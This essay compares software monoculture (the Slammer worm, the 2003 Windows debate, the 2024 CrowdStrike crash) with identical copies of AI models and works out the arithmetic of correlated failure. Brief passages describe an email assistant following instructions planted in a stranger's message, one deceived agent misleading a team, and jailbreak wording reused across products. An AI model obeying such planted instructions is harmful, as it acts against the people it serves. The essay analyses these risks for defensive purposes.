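# Software monoculture and the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage as precedents for replicated AI flaws

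## Copies, updates and shared flaws

A software monoculture is a population of computers in which most run the same software. The term comes from biology, where it means a population of one organism, such as a field of a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Software has a similar weakness because every copy of a program contains the mistakes in the original, so an event that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too. The best-documented cases are the computer worms of the early 2000s, such as Slammer, and the crash of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of Windows computers within hours.

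AI developers also work with copies, training a model once and then running it many times in parallel for customers who may have little else in common. If a widely used model had a serious flaw, all of those customers would be using the flawed model. The worms and the CrowdStrike crash are the obvious precedents, but it is less clear how much of what happened to the computers would happen to the models.

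Computers can form a monoculture by sharing only some of their software. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, defines a monoculture as any environment where most systems run apparently identical components "for some or all services". By that definition, an airline and a hospital that run the same security product can belong to one monoculture, even if their computers differ in almost every other way. Uniformity also has advantages, because identical machines cost less to manage and staff who move between departments need less training.

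### Operating systems, patches and worms

An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the program that runs a computer's other programs. It divides memory and processor time among them, stores their files, and passes data to and from the screen, disk and network. Its core is the kernel, which has unrestricted control of the machine. When a word processor fails, the kernel closes it and the rest of the computer keeps running, but no lower layer of software can do the same for the kernel, so a failure in kernel code usually halts the whole machine. Other companies' software can also run in the kernel. Security software often does, because from there it can monitor every other program and is hard for an attacker to switch off.

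Large programs contain mistakes that their makers have not found. Some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker take control of the computer. A security patch changes the program to remove a vulnerability, but it protects a machine only once it is installed, and for a long time installing it was the owner's job. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that when the Slammer worm struck, the patch for the vulnerability it used was already six months old. The paper described two groups who did not keep up with patches: ordinary owners who did not understand the technology, and operators of critical systems who could not risk a change, since a patch may introduce a new fault.

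Vendors have since taken over much of this work. They send changes to all their customers' machines through an update channel, usually over the internet and often without any action by the owner. A fast channel reduces how long a known vulnerability stays open, but it can also spread a vendor's mistake to every customer within hours. Anyone who proposes slowing the channel has to account for the attacks that would succeed during the delay.

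A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. A typical worm tries network addresses, often at random, and sends each a message that exploits one particular vulnerability. A computer with that vulnerability runs the worm's code and starts sending messages of its own, while other computers are unaffected. Early on, the number of infected machines grows roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends on how many of the addresses belong to vulnerable computers. That number is higher when most computers run the same vulnerable software. Geer and colleagues argued that Slammer and another worm, Nimda, spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

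### Weights, instances and harnesses

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that fix a model's behaviour by adjusting how much each part of its input counts. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, during which it picks up patterns in the data, and then trains it further for particular uses. A flaw in a model therefore tends to arise from a great many weights together and to appear only with certain inputs. It seldom sits in a line of code that an engineer can find and correct. The developer can retrain the model or put filters around it, but neither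 is as precise as an ordinary patch.

A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in service, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software. Clinton was describing only Anthropic's servers in 2024. The software around a model can vary from server to server, but the weights cannot, because a model with different weights is a different model.

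An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context, meaning the instructions, conversation and documents it has received so far. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual when a language model runs, distinguishes the hardware that runs the model from the model as it runs on a single conversation. Several pieces of hardware may together process one conversation, so an instance need not correspond to one physical copy. The conversation is a better unit than the hardware for counting failures, because each conversation has its own task and context. However, some products switch a single conversation between a standard model and a slower one that reasons at more length, so two people who use the same product may not be relying on the same weights.

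Instances do not normally share memory. The essay *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds that many exist only briefly, to carry out one part of a job without any information about the rest. A mistake by one instance therefore stays there unless something carries it to another, as a shared document or a direct message could. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how it wants its model to behave, covers a third route, in which one instance of Claude divides up a task, sends instructions to other instances and receives their results.

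Most customers use the model through a product and never handle its weights. In the product, the model runs inside a harness, which is the software, settings and standing instructions around it. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction when they call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The standing instructions are usually a system prompt, a text that the model receives along with the user's words.

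Most commonly, the provider keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and a second company, which Anthropic calls an operator, builds the product. Each time a user sends a message, the operator's software passes it and the system prompt to the provider through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to make requests of another. The provider's servers run the model and return its answer. A bank's help desk, a homework app and a programming tool can all run on the same weights under different names, and their users may not know it.

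A provider that serves a model from its own machines can replace it for every user in an afternoon. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those files from the thousands of computers that already hold them.

The harness also makes copies behave differently. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for information about medication. Claude should be more cautious about answering if the system prompt says that users may be emotionally vulnerable, and more willing if it says that Claude is working with medical teams in intensive care. A flaw in the weights may therefore show up in one product but not in another. A harness can also have its own flaws, which reach every user of that product but not users of other products built on the same model.

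### The argument from precedent

The case for treating worms and the CrowdStrike crash as warnings about AI rests on four premises:

1. Copies share flaws.
2. A common trigger, a spreading fault or a central update can make them fail together.
3. Many simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time.
4. The failure outruns the human response.

The precedents support these premises to different degrees, and each needs its own test, on software and then on AI.

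Copies of a piece of software share flaws almost by definition, because they are identical files. A replicated flaw is a defect present in every copy because all the copies come from the same original. Copies of a model's weights share flaws in the same way, but whether a flaw causes a failure depends on context, which varies. Anthropic evidently still regards the copies as linked. It asks Claude to imagine a thousand people sending the same message, reasoning that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices", and it warns that an error can recur across conversations and become harder to correct. Different models may share flaws too, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they also tend to make the same mistakes.

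A replicated flaw does no harm until something triggers it. The second premise concerns correlated failure, in which several copies fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Software has had large correlated failures, some spread by contagion and others by central update. The evidence for AI is thinner. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) briefly surveys the risks when similar AI agents work together, including that they react to the same information in the same way at the same time and that they pass errors to one another through a network. These are ways a joint failure could happen, but they don't show how often it does.

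Failures do more damage when they happen at the same time. Suppose a firm has 365 computers and one technician, who repairs one a day. If one computer breaks each morning for a year, the firm loses 365 computer-days of work. If all of them break on the same morning, the last one waits a year for its repair, and the firm loses 66,795 computer-days, or 183 times as much. Spare machines would normally reduce the loss, but as Geer and colleagues observed, extra computers with the same vulnerability don't help against an attack that can reach them all.

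The sum is based on each machine needing a separate repair, but a provider that runs its model on its own servers may be able to correct every copy with one change. A failure that affects everyone at once, and that everyone notices as a result, could then do less damage than scattered errors that nobody connects. The third premise is therefore weaker than it looks for some AI failures, and strongest when the harm is done before the correction.

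Schneider concluded that defences that slow an attack's spread through a monoculture have to be automatic, because attacks can spread so rapidly. With an AI failure, people might respond too late because they don't notice it. A crashed computer is hard to miss, but a model's plausible wrong answer sets off no alarm, and the error can continue for weeks before anyone traces it to the model.

### Shared flaw, contagion and central update

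Discussions of monoculture often conflate three different problems. The first is a flaw that every copy has. If a spreadsheet program rounds a certain sum wrongly, every copy will do so, even on computers with no network connection. The second is contagion, in which a fault spreads from copy to copy, as when each server infected by Slammer went on to infect others. The third is a bad change that a central source sends to every copy, as when CrowdStrike distributed its faulty file to customers' machines, which did not infect one another.

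Contagion, faulty updates and shared flaws call for different responses. Disconnecting machines from each other stops contagion, but it would not have helped a computer that already had CrowdStrike's file. Halting a release protects machines that have not yet received it, but does not stop a worm, which spreads without a vendor. Neither measure removes a flaw that is already in every copy. To deal with such a flaw, someone has to repair the original and replace the copies, or enough of the population has to be running something else.

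The timing differs too. Contagion starts small and accelerates, so an early alarm can protect most of the population. A central update can hit all its targets almost simultaneously. A shared flaw with no common trigger may produce failures scattered over years that each look like an isolated accident. But if the trigger is a date, every copy will encounter it at once because their clocks agree.

Actual incidents tend to combine these mechanisms. Slammer spread by contagion, but only among machines with the same vulnerability. CrowdStrike's centrally distributed update triggered a bug that was already in every copy of its program. Something similar could happen with AI if a provider changed a system prompt and the new wording triggered a bad tendency in the weights. Withdrawing the prompt would end the failures, but the tendency would remain, and other wording could trigger it again.

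## The monoculture argument against Windows and the replies to it

*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) questioned the practice of making every copy of a program identical. It accepted that identical copies behave consistently and are easier to debug and maintain. But an attacker who learns to break into one computer can then break into every other computer with the same setup, so attacking a thousand takes little more effort than attacking one. Forrest and colleagues reasoned that if each machine needed its own attack, only the most valuable sites would be worth the effort, and their owners could use stronger protection. Researchers had already noticed that the Morris worm of 1988 could infect only a few types of machine. Forrest and colleagues wanted to create such differences on purpose, by introducing small random variations, unnoticeable to users,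 between copies of a program.

They compared computers with ecosystems without using the word "monoculture", which Strassmann (1998) used in *Microsoft*, a column for the trade paper *Computerworld*. He warned that Windows, together with the network that Microsoft used to update it, would eventually make a "universal systems crash" feasible, and he expected terrorists or a hostile state to cause it. In *Depend on Microsoft?*, Strassmann (2004) imagined someone rigging one of Microsoft's regular updates to destroy the company's software everywhere. This scenario is closer than any worm to what happened in July 2024, although CrowdStrike's faulty file was an accident.

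### The 2003 report

The argument reached a wide audience on 24 September 2003, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association published *CyberInsecurity*. Some of Microsoft's biggest rivals belonged to this trade group, but the seven authors said the group had not paid them.

Geer and colleagues began by inferring from Windows' market share that a vulnerability in one networked computer was probably present in nearly all the others. The research firm IDC put Windows at 94% of American consumer sales in 2002, and another firm, OneStat, put its share above 97%.

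They then found only two kinds of attack that could harm a whole society. The first hits something unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control. A country can identify such targets and assign its best people to guard them. The second kind cascades, with each captured machine attacking others. Cascades start among ordinary home and office computers, which are powerful, poorly maintained and too numerous to guard one by one. The Nimda worm could enter through any of five vulnerabilities, so an owner who had patched four of them was still exposed.

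Engineers usually protect a service by duplicating its parts. A hospital with two generators seldom loses both at once, because a worn bearing in one doesn't affect the other. Duplication works when faults strike at random, but it fails when a single cause can reach every copy, as when both generators draw on the same contaminated fuel. A worm is such a cause, so Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversity in the kinds of machine used, which protects against cascades.

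They added that Windows computers shared an unusually large number of flaws. They used a rule of thumb that a program's complexity grows with the square of its length. By common estimates, Windows was four to six times as long as competing systems, so they assumed it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The figure depends on that rule, since nobody had counted the flaws.

Better programming could reduce the number of flaws in Windows, but every copy would still have the same ones. In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, the developer Mike Gunderloy objected that the Apache web server ran more websites than Microsoft's server did and had suffered no comparable worms. He blamed Microsoft's worms on its shoddy work and on the number of skilled people who disliked the company. If he was right, a popular program suffers an epidemic only if it also has a flaw that somebody is able and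 willing to exploit.

The last premise was that customers could not fix the problem on their own. Microsoft had tied its programs closely to Windows and to each other, and anyone who had to exchange Office documents with colleagues needed Office. The sociologist Charles Perrow later argued in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008) that this preference for integrated over modular design was a larger cause of attacks than faulty code.

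Since the market would not correct itself, Geer and colleagues wanted governments to require that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They said this would make the monoculture risk moot, which was probably too optimistic. In his 2005 article *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer cited research by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the machines communicating with one another, a share that a 50% limit would permit.

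Their other demands were meant to let customers leave Microsoft. They wanted the company to publish the specifications of its main components so that other companies could build replacements. They suggested that regulators might also forbid it to release Office for Windows until equally good versions for Linux and the Mac were ready. They opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company because the public would then have two monopolies. They also argued that users harmed by a security flaw should be able to sue, and that a company that locked its customers into a monoculture should be responsible when the monoculture failed.

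Geer was chief technology officer of AtStake, a security consultancy that worked closely with Microsoft. The day after the report appeared, AtStake announced that he no longer worked there, according to *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (HeraldNet, 2003). The company said it had not approved his part in the report, and both it and Microsoft denied that Microsoft had asked for the dismissal. AtStake said Geer's last day had been Tuesday, the day before the report's release, according to *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003). But in a statement quoted in *Sidebar* (Verton, 2003), AtStake's chief executive said he told Geer of his dismissal after the release.

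This may help explain who felt free to support the argument in public, though it has no bearing on whether the argument was correct. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, told reporters that other experts had agreed with the report but could not take part openly.

Few buyers changed their plans. Within ten days of publication, members of Congress questioned the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture. Geer noted that the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software.

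### Why many experts preferred one system

Microsoft's security managers had answered the comparison with farming before the 2003 report. Strassmann's *the pernicious characteristics of monocultures*, an essay for the American television programme *Frontline*, had retold the story of the Irish potato famine. Lipner and Schmidt replied in *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers* that a farmer cannot alter a potato to resist a new blight, but a programmer can alter a program. After the "I Love You" virus, Microsoft changed its Outlook email program to make it harder for such viruses to spread, and millions of users could install the change a day after it appeared.

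Computer owners were free to install the patch, but as Slammer showed, many owners don't install patches. The reply is stronger for an AI model that runs on its provider's servers, because customers have nothing to install.

Lipner and Schmidt also pointed out that supposedly independent versions of Unix and Linux contained the same components, such as the mail program Sendmail, and therefore the same vulnerabilities. Customers often did not know they depended on this code. This is a fair defence of Microsoft, but it makes shared code look more dangerous, because buying from different companies may not produce any diversity.

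Cost was the most practical objection. Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, in a pair of short articles under the heading *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He argued that a company running several kinds of computer has to write its own applications several times, which is expensive and complicated. Airlines standardise their aircraft for the same reason, although a design defect could ground the whole fleet. He also reminded security specialists that companies own computers to get work done. Aucsmith thought that computers already had diversity where it was useful, in antivirus programs and firewalls.

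In June 2004, Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief trustworthy computing strategist, at a conference of system administrators in Boston. Charney cited Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s so that any of its pilots could fly any of its planes. Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*, reported that Charney conceded an order to ground the 737 would stop the airline, but said Southwest accepted this risk in return for the savings. Companies that standardised on Windows made a similar trade-off, and also found it easier to install patches. Geer answered that some owners never install patches, and that their infected machines attack everyone else. About two-thirds of the audience favoured more diversity, both before and after the debate.

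A single airline can sensibly choose one type of plane because passengers have other airlines. If every airline chose the same type, grounding it would stop air travel. Readers of Schneier's blog later made much the same point about farms, saying that one farmer may grow a single variety of potato without harm if the neighbours grow others. The cost argument is therefore good advice for a company, but it does not address Geer and colleagues' concern about the risk to a whole country.

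Schneier had partly changed his mind by 2010. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, his essay of that year, still called monoculture dangerous but found three faults in the analysis he had signed. One was that it had played down the cost of diversity, and he improved on Aucsmith's argument by connecting that cost to security. Expertise is scarce, he argued, so a single operating system that experts have locked down is much safer than two that less skilled administrators have configured. Gunderloy had similarly asked whether a company's staff could secure eight different web servers better than one.

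Another of the faults was the assumption that Windows computers were a monoculture, which Marcus Ranum, a security specialist and the report's best-known critic, had attacked from the start. In a passage quoted by Geer (2004) in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Ranum wrote that his machine had its own combination of patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software. He argued that there would be a monoculture only if every machine matched in all these respects, which he was sure would never happen. Ranum (2005), in *Re*, a post to a mailing list, called the whole concept "ridiculous".

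Schneier came to agree that such differences matter, and cited the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Storm is a doubtful test because it relied largely on tricking people into opening attachments and links. The upper estimate of ten million is also a large number of infections, even though it is less than 1% of the possible victims.

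Geer had replied that machines form a monoculture if enough of them share a vulnerability, even if they are not identical, and that nobody may know how many is enough until an attack succeeds. This definition seems right to me.

 Differences in browser settings or antivirus software protect a machine only if they happen to block the route that a worm takes.

The two sides also disagreed about shared standards. Chris Wysopal, AtStake's research director, told Fisher that problems in TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, affect every computer online, and that nobody had proposed removing it. Geer answered that many companies can write their own programs to follow the same rules. He attributed a flaw in equipment that used SNMP, a standard for managing networks, to nearly everyone's reliance on one piece of code for reading the messages.

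Schneier's remaining objection was that two systems are little better than one. South American potatoes are safe because there are hundreds of varieties, he argued, but no company can run hundreds of operating systems. Charney had gone further in the Boston debate. According to an audience member's notes (cdevers, 2004, *USENIX '04*), he said that an attacker could easily write an attack for both Windows and Linux, and that only millions of different platforms would make a real difference. A Google employee added that diversity had not helped at Google, because an attack on Windows machines could flood the network and leave the Unix servers without enough bandwidth.

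This argument is persuasive for a determined attacker but much weaker for an accident, because in an accident nobody is trying to disable the other half of the machines. A reader who replied to Schneier's *Software Monoculture*, the blog version of the essay, described such a case. McAfee's antivirus program mistook part of Windows for a virus and made the reader's Windows machines useless, while a few Linux and Mac computers kept the work going.

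Schneier also argued that a mixed network may be less secure than a uniform one, since it is roughly as secure as its weakest part, which an attacker can choose to target. That is true when a thief needs only one way in to steal a company's customer list, but not when a hospital wants to keep admitting patients, because it is better off if half its computers survive. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference, as Geer and colleagues mainly feared everything stopping at once, while their critics were often thinking of break-ins.

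In his half of the 2010 exchange, Ranum also argued that the predicted catastrophe had not happened. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) agreed that attackers had broken into systems every week for fifteen years while the internet kept working. It credited companies' skill at recovering from disasters, which it considered much greater than their skill at preventing them. Such recovery depends on having backups and enough people to restore them, and a failure that hits every company at once strains both.

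### Three kinds of attack

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to require that all its new desktop computers run nearly the same versions of the same software. Its chief information officer's staff asked for advice, and on 30 October eighteen speakers from universities and industry met in Virginia to discuss the security risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Schneier) wrote up the findings and sorted attacks by who had introduced the weakness.

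| Kind of attack | Who introduced the weakness | Effect of uniform software | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The administrator or user who set up the machine | Lowers the risk | One setup, prepared and locked down by experts |
| Technology | The company that wrote the software | Raises the risk | Artificial diversity, and automatic monitoring to slow the spread |
| Trust | The architect who decided which machines may rely on which | Does not remove the risk, though mixed software makes it worse | Fewer privileges for each machine |

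A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how a machine is set up, such as a password nobody changed or a service left running by accident. In a varied network, each machine has to be configured separately, and someone is likely to get one wrong. Experts can take far more care over a single setup that everyone uses. The participants believed configuration errors were the most common weakness at the time, which made this a strong reason for uniformity. They had no figures to support that belief, though Schneider and Birman thought the National Security Agency probably did.

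Technology attacks exploit mistakes in the software, and Geer and colleagues were right that uniformity makes them more dangerous. Preventing configuration attacks would increase that danger, because attackers who lost those easy targets would turn to the flaws that every desktop shared.

Trust attacks begin with one captured machine and exploit other machines' trust in it. Organisations often group computers into enclaves, inside which machines trust one another more than they trust outsiders. If the machines in an enclave all differ, they have different vulnerabilities, and an attacker can capture whichever is easiest and use it to attack the rest. Schneier's point about the weakest part therefore holds only where the parts trust each other, so two airlines with separate networks lose nothing by running different software.

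The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and to add artificial diversity to it. The two are compatible because they apply to different features of a computer. The settings, menus and versions that administrators care about would be the same everywhere. Many attacks depend on details that administrators never see, such as where in memory a program keeps its data, and the computer can vary these at random. The Air Force would get one setup that experts could perfect, and an attack built for one machine would often fail on the next. Windows Vista already varied its memory layout and Windows XP did not, so Schneider and Birman urged a quick move to Vista. Geer had lost the argument for rival operating systems, but when Microsoft announced the feature in 2006 he felt "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

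The combination has limits. An attack built for the wrong memory layout tends to crash the program, and in combat a crash may be as harmful as a break-in. The protection is also probabilistic, so some attacks will get through. And it doesn't protect against features that work as intended but were unwise to include. Schneider and Birman gave the example of email that can run programs and open files. Every version has to offer these features, however it arranges its memory, so an attacker can misuse them in every version.

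### The three kinds applied to AI models

Schneider and Birman wrote about attacks on desktop computers, so extending their scheme to AI models, and to accidents as well as attacks, is an interpretation rather than their finding. The extension works fairly well because the scheme depends on who introduced a weakness, and AI products have people in the same three roles. An operator sets up the product, a developer trains the model, and an architect decides what the model may do and whose information it relies on.

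Faults in the harness resemble misconfiguration. Suppose a clinic gives a model access to its records so that it can book appointments, but also leaves it able to delete records. The clinic made the mistake and can fix it without the developer's help. Uniformity is useful here for the reasons the workshop gave. Operators who all use one model can learn from each other which settings are safe, while a clinic with five models would have to test its instructions on all five, since models may respond differently to the same words. But if thousands of operators copy a recommended setup that contains a mistake, that mistake becomes a replicated flaw.

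A fault in a model's weights is like a defect in a product. If training has left a model prone to misread a certain drug abbreviation, every pharmacy service built on it may make that error, and no pharmacy can retrain the model. Attackers also benefit, because wording that gets one product to break its rules is worth trying on every other product with the same weights, much like the attack scripts that worried Forrest and colleagues.

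Ranum's objection also applies to AI models, because they run in different harnesses. Geer's answer applies too, because the danger depends on how many products share the weakness, even if they differ in other ways. Finding that number requires testing the same inputs on many products.

The workshop's remedy for technology attacks, varying a program's memory layout, is harder to apply to AI models. In ordinary software it disrupts only attackers, because honest users never rely on the layout. An attack on a model often consists of ordinary sentences, which the model is built to respond to, and moving its weights in memory would not change its answers. Forrest and colleagues had already warned that random variation cannot fix flaws in what a program is specified to do, and many faults in models are closer to those flaws than to a predictable memory address. The technique can still protect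 the ordinary software that runs a model. But in a monoculture of models, the weights themselves lack the simple protection that made a monoculture of desktops acceptable to the workshop.

Misplaced trust arises when an architect lets a model act on information it should not rely on. For example, an assistant that reads its owner's email may follow instructions in a stranger's message. In a team of AI agents that accept one another's messages, a single deceived agent can mislead the rest. If the agents run on different models, an attacker can target the one that is easiest to deceive, as in a mixed enclave.

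Variety helps an attacker when one failure is enough to do harm, but it protects a system when several members have to fail together, as when one instance checks another's work. A second copy of the same model may have the same blind spot and approve the error. A different model is more likely to notice it, though the advantage is smaller than one might hope, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that different models often make the same mistakes.

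Some faults belong to more than one class. The assistant that obeys a stranger's email was carelessly designed by its architect, but its weights are also defective, since a model that could reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's would ignore the email. Only the developer can repair the model, but until then the architect can prevent any assistant that reads strangers' messages from sending money.

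## How a shared flaw changes the odds, and what copies of an AI model share

Both sides of the Windows debate accepted that similar machines can fail together, but they seldom said how strongly those failures are correlated. When there are thousands of copies, even a very small correlation matters.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose a company runs N copies of a program, and each copy has a probability p of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is Np, whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values add in either case. Ten thousand copies that each fail one day in a thousand will average ten failures a day. A population of identical programs and a mixed one with the same p have the same average, but they differ in how much the failures cluster on the same days.

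The correlation r measures how strongly failures bunch together. If each copy fails with probability p and one has failed, the chance that a second has failed too is p + r(1 − p). This is just p when r is 0, and it rises to certainty when r is 1. When failures are rare, even a small correlation raises this chance considerably. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, it is about 1.1%, eleven times the ordinary chance.

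To find how far the daily total strays from its average, count each copy as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance, the standard measure of spread, is p(1 − p) for a single copy. In the total, the N copies contribute Np(1 − p) between them, and every ordered pair of different copies adds another rp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) such pairs, which gives:

Variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

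Ten thousand copies make almost 100 million ordered pairs, which is why a small r has such a large effect.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in failures. For the 10,000 copies, it is about 3 when r = 0, so most days have between 5 and 15 failures. It rises to about 32 when r = 0.01 and to about 316 when r = 1. With an average of 10, the standard deviation can reach 316 only if almost every day has no failures and a rare day has thousands.

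The same sum shows how many independent copies the population is worth. Dividing the variance by N² gives the variance of the failure rate, p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For n independent copies it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

Effective number of independent copies = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for surveys that question people in clusters, since thirty pupils from one class tell a researcher less than thirty pupils from thirty schools. With r = 0.01, the 10,000 copies count as about 99 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, or 100. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that vote on an answer. As the group grows, the variance of their average levels off near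 p(1 − p)r instead of shrinking to zero.

| 10,000 copies, p = 0.001 | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 32 | about 316 |
| Effectively independent copies | 10,000 | about 99 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | depends on the cause | 0.1% |
| Chance that every copy fails | practically zero | depends on the cause | 0.1% |

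Perfect correlation makes days with at least one failure much rarer. With 10,000 independent copies, only about one day in 22,000 passes without a failure, compared with 999 days in 1,000 when the copies are perfectly correlated. On the remaining day, all 10,000 correlated copies fail together, which would have a probability of 1 in 10^30,000 if they were independent.

This makes a monoculture hard to judge by its record. If r is 1, there is a 90% chance of no failures in 100 days, even though the long-run average is still ten a day. Engineers can estimate p within days if the copies fail independently, but if failures are fully correlated, they may wait years for the first one, which will affect every copy at once.

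When the correlation r is between 0 and 1, two populations can have the same r but different chances that most members fail together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical paper on teams of AI agents, makes this point. Two ways of reaching r = 0.01 illustrate it.

The first uses a model from *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals. Each day has its own failure rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and the copies then fail independently at that rate. At least one of the 10,000 copies fails on only about 37% of days. More than 100 fail on about 2% of days, and all 10,000 practically never fail on the same day.

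In the second case the copies are independent except that, on one day in 100,000, something stops them all. The average is still 10 and r is still 0.01, but a few copies fail almost every day, and about once in 270 years every copy fails at once. A background hazard that varies from day to day, such as an unreliable network, behaves like the first case, while a faulty central update behaves like the second. Someone who knew only p and r could not tell which to prepare for.

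### Geer's estimate for a single company

Geer did a simpler version of this calculation in 2005, for infections instead of crashes. He let x be the chance that any one employee's computer is infected from outside during the threat, and y the number of computers. He assumed that an infection anywhere in the company would spread to all of it, because many companies defended the edge of their network but little inside it. The company avoids infection only if every computer does, so its chance of infection is 1 − (1 − x)^y.

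Geer asked how large x must be for even odds of losing the company. With 5,000 seats, meaning employees with a computer each, the answer was 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 seats, it was about 1 in 144,000. He put the number of websites at 25 million. If each employee of the larger company visited one site at random, about 175 infected sites worldwide would make losing the company more likely than not.

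A reader who signed as Joe A, commenting on *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005), a post on Schneier's blog, agreed with Geer's conclusion but objected to the formula. Multiplying (1 − x) by itself y times is valid only if machines become infected independently, and machines in a monoculture do not, especially when administrators install the same versions and patches on all of them.

The objection is correct, but it means that Geer's formula overstates the risk to a single company, because correlation makes "at least one infection" less likely for a given x. Under the beta model with r = 0.01, that probability drops from 50% to about 5% for the 5,000-seat company. The formula also leaves out the danger that worried Geer most in 2003, that many companies with the same software would fail together.

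Another commenter, Filias Cupio, questioned the assumption that one infection would reach every machine. A firm with 1,000 machines could split its network into ten parts with firewalls between them, which he thought far easier than supporting ten operating systems. Splitting the network would help contain a worm, but not a faulty central update.

Geer thought there were only two consistent policies. A company could embrace monoculture, because identical machines let it manage its risks consistently, or avoid monoculture in order to survive. The arithmetic supports both policies, because machines whose failures are correlated have more trouble-free days but worse bad days than machines that fail independently.

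### What correlation means for instances of one model

Instances of an AI model are harder to compare than two crashed computers that ran the same program in the same way, because the instances have the same weights but different contexts, and often different harnesses. Two instances can also answer exactly the same question differently, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks among them at random. This step is called sampling.

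Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, worked out what r means under these conditions. For any particular question, instances that don't communicate answer independently, each with the same chance of being right. That chance varies from question to question, however, and the variation produces the correlation:

r = (variance of the success rate across questions) / (p(1 − p))

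Here p is the average success rate, though the average failure rate would give the same result. The correlation arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, even if the instances do not influence each other.

A model that gets 90% of questions right could have an r of either 0 or 1. If it has a 90% chance of getting each question right, r is 0, and a majority vote among many copies will almost always be correct. If it always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, r is 1 and a vote adds nothing.

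Bertalanič and Fortuna had earlier described independent samples as having zero correlation by construction, in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). This is compatible with their later statement, because the earlier one applies to a single fixed question and the later one to a whole set of questions.

Identical weights therefore do not, on their own, make instances fail together. Ten thousand instances working on unrelated tasks will fail more or less independently, even if the model is perfectly consistent, because a blind spot affects only the instances whose tasks involve it. Instances can fail together only if they share a trigger, and the simplest shared trigger is being asked the same question.

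The size of the effect depends on how often instances share a trigger. Suppose r is 0.7 for pairs of instances with the same question and zero for pairs with unrelated questions. If 1% of all pairs have the same question, the correlation across the whole population is 1% of 0.7, or 0.007, and 10,000 instances count as about 141 independent ones. That percentage can change quickly. A news story may lead many people to ask the same thing on the same afternoon, or thousands of operators may copy one recommended prompt. Either would raise r across the population without any change to the model's weights.

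### How consistently one model errs

Researchers can estimate r for a shared question by asking a model the same thing many times. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their questions 64 times each. They calculated how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. This share, called the intraclass correlation, is Fortuna and Bertalanič's r.

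On GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks that require tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.30 and 0.66 depending on the difficulty level, and GPT-5 between 0.63 and 0.77. On FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents, eight combinations of models and search tools ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. By the formula for effective numbers, any number of copies given the same question would count as between 1.3 and 3.3 independent ones.

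Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high value as good because it means an agent behaves predictably. That is right for a customer who relies on one agent. Across many customers, though, it also means that when the model gets a question wrong, most people who ask that question will get a wrong answer.

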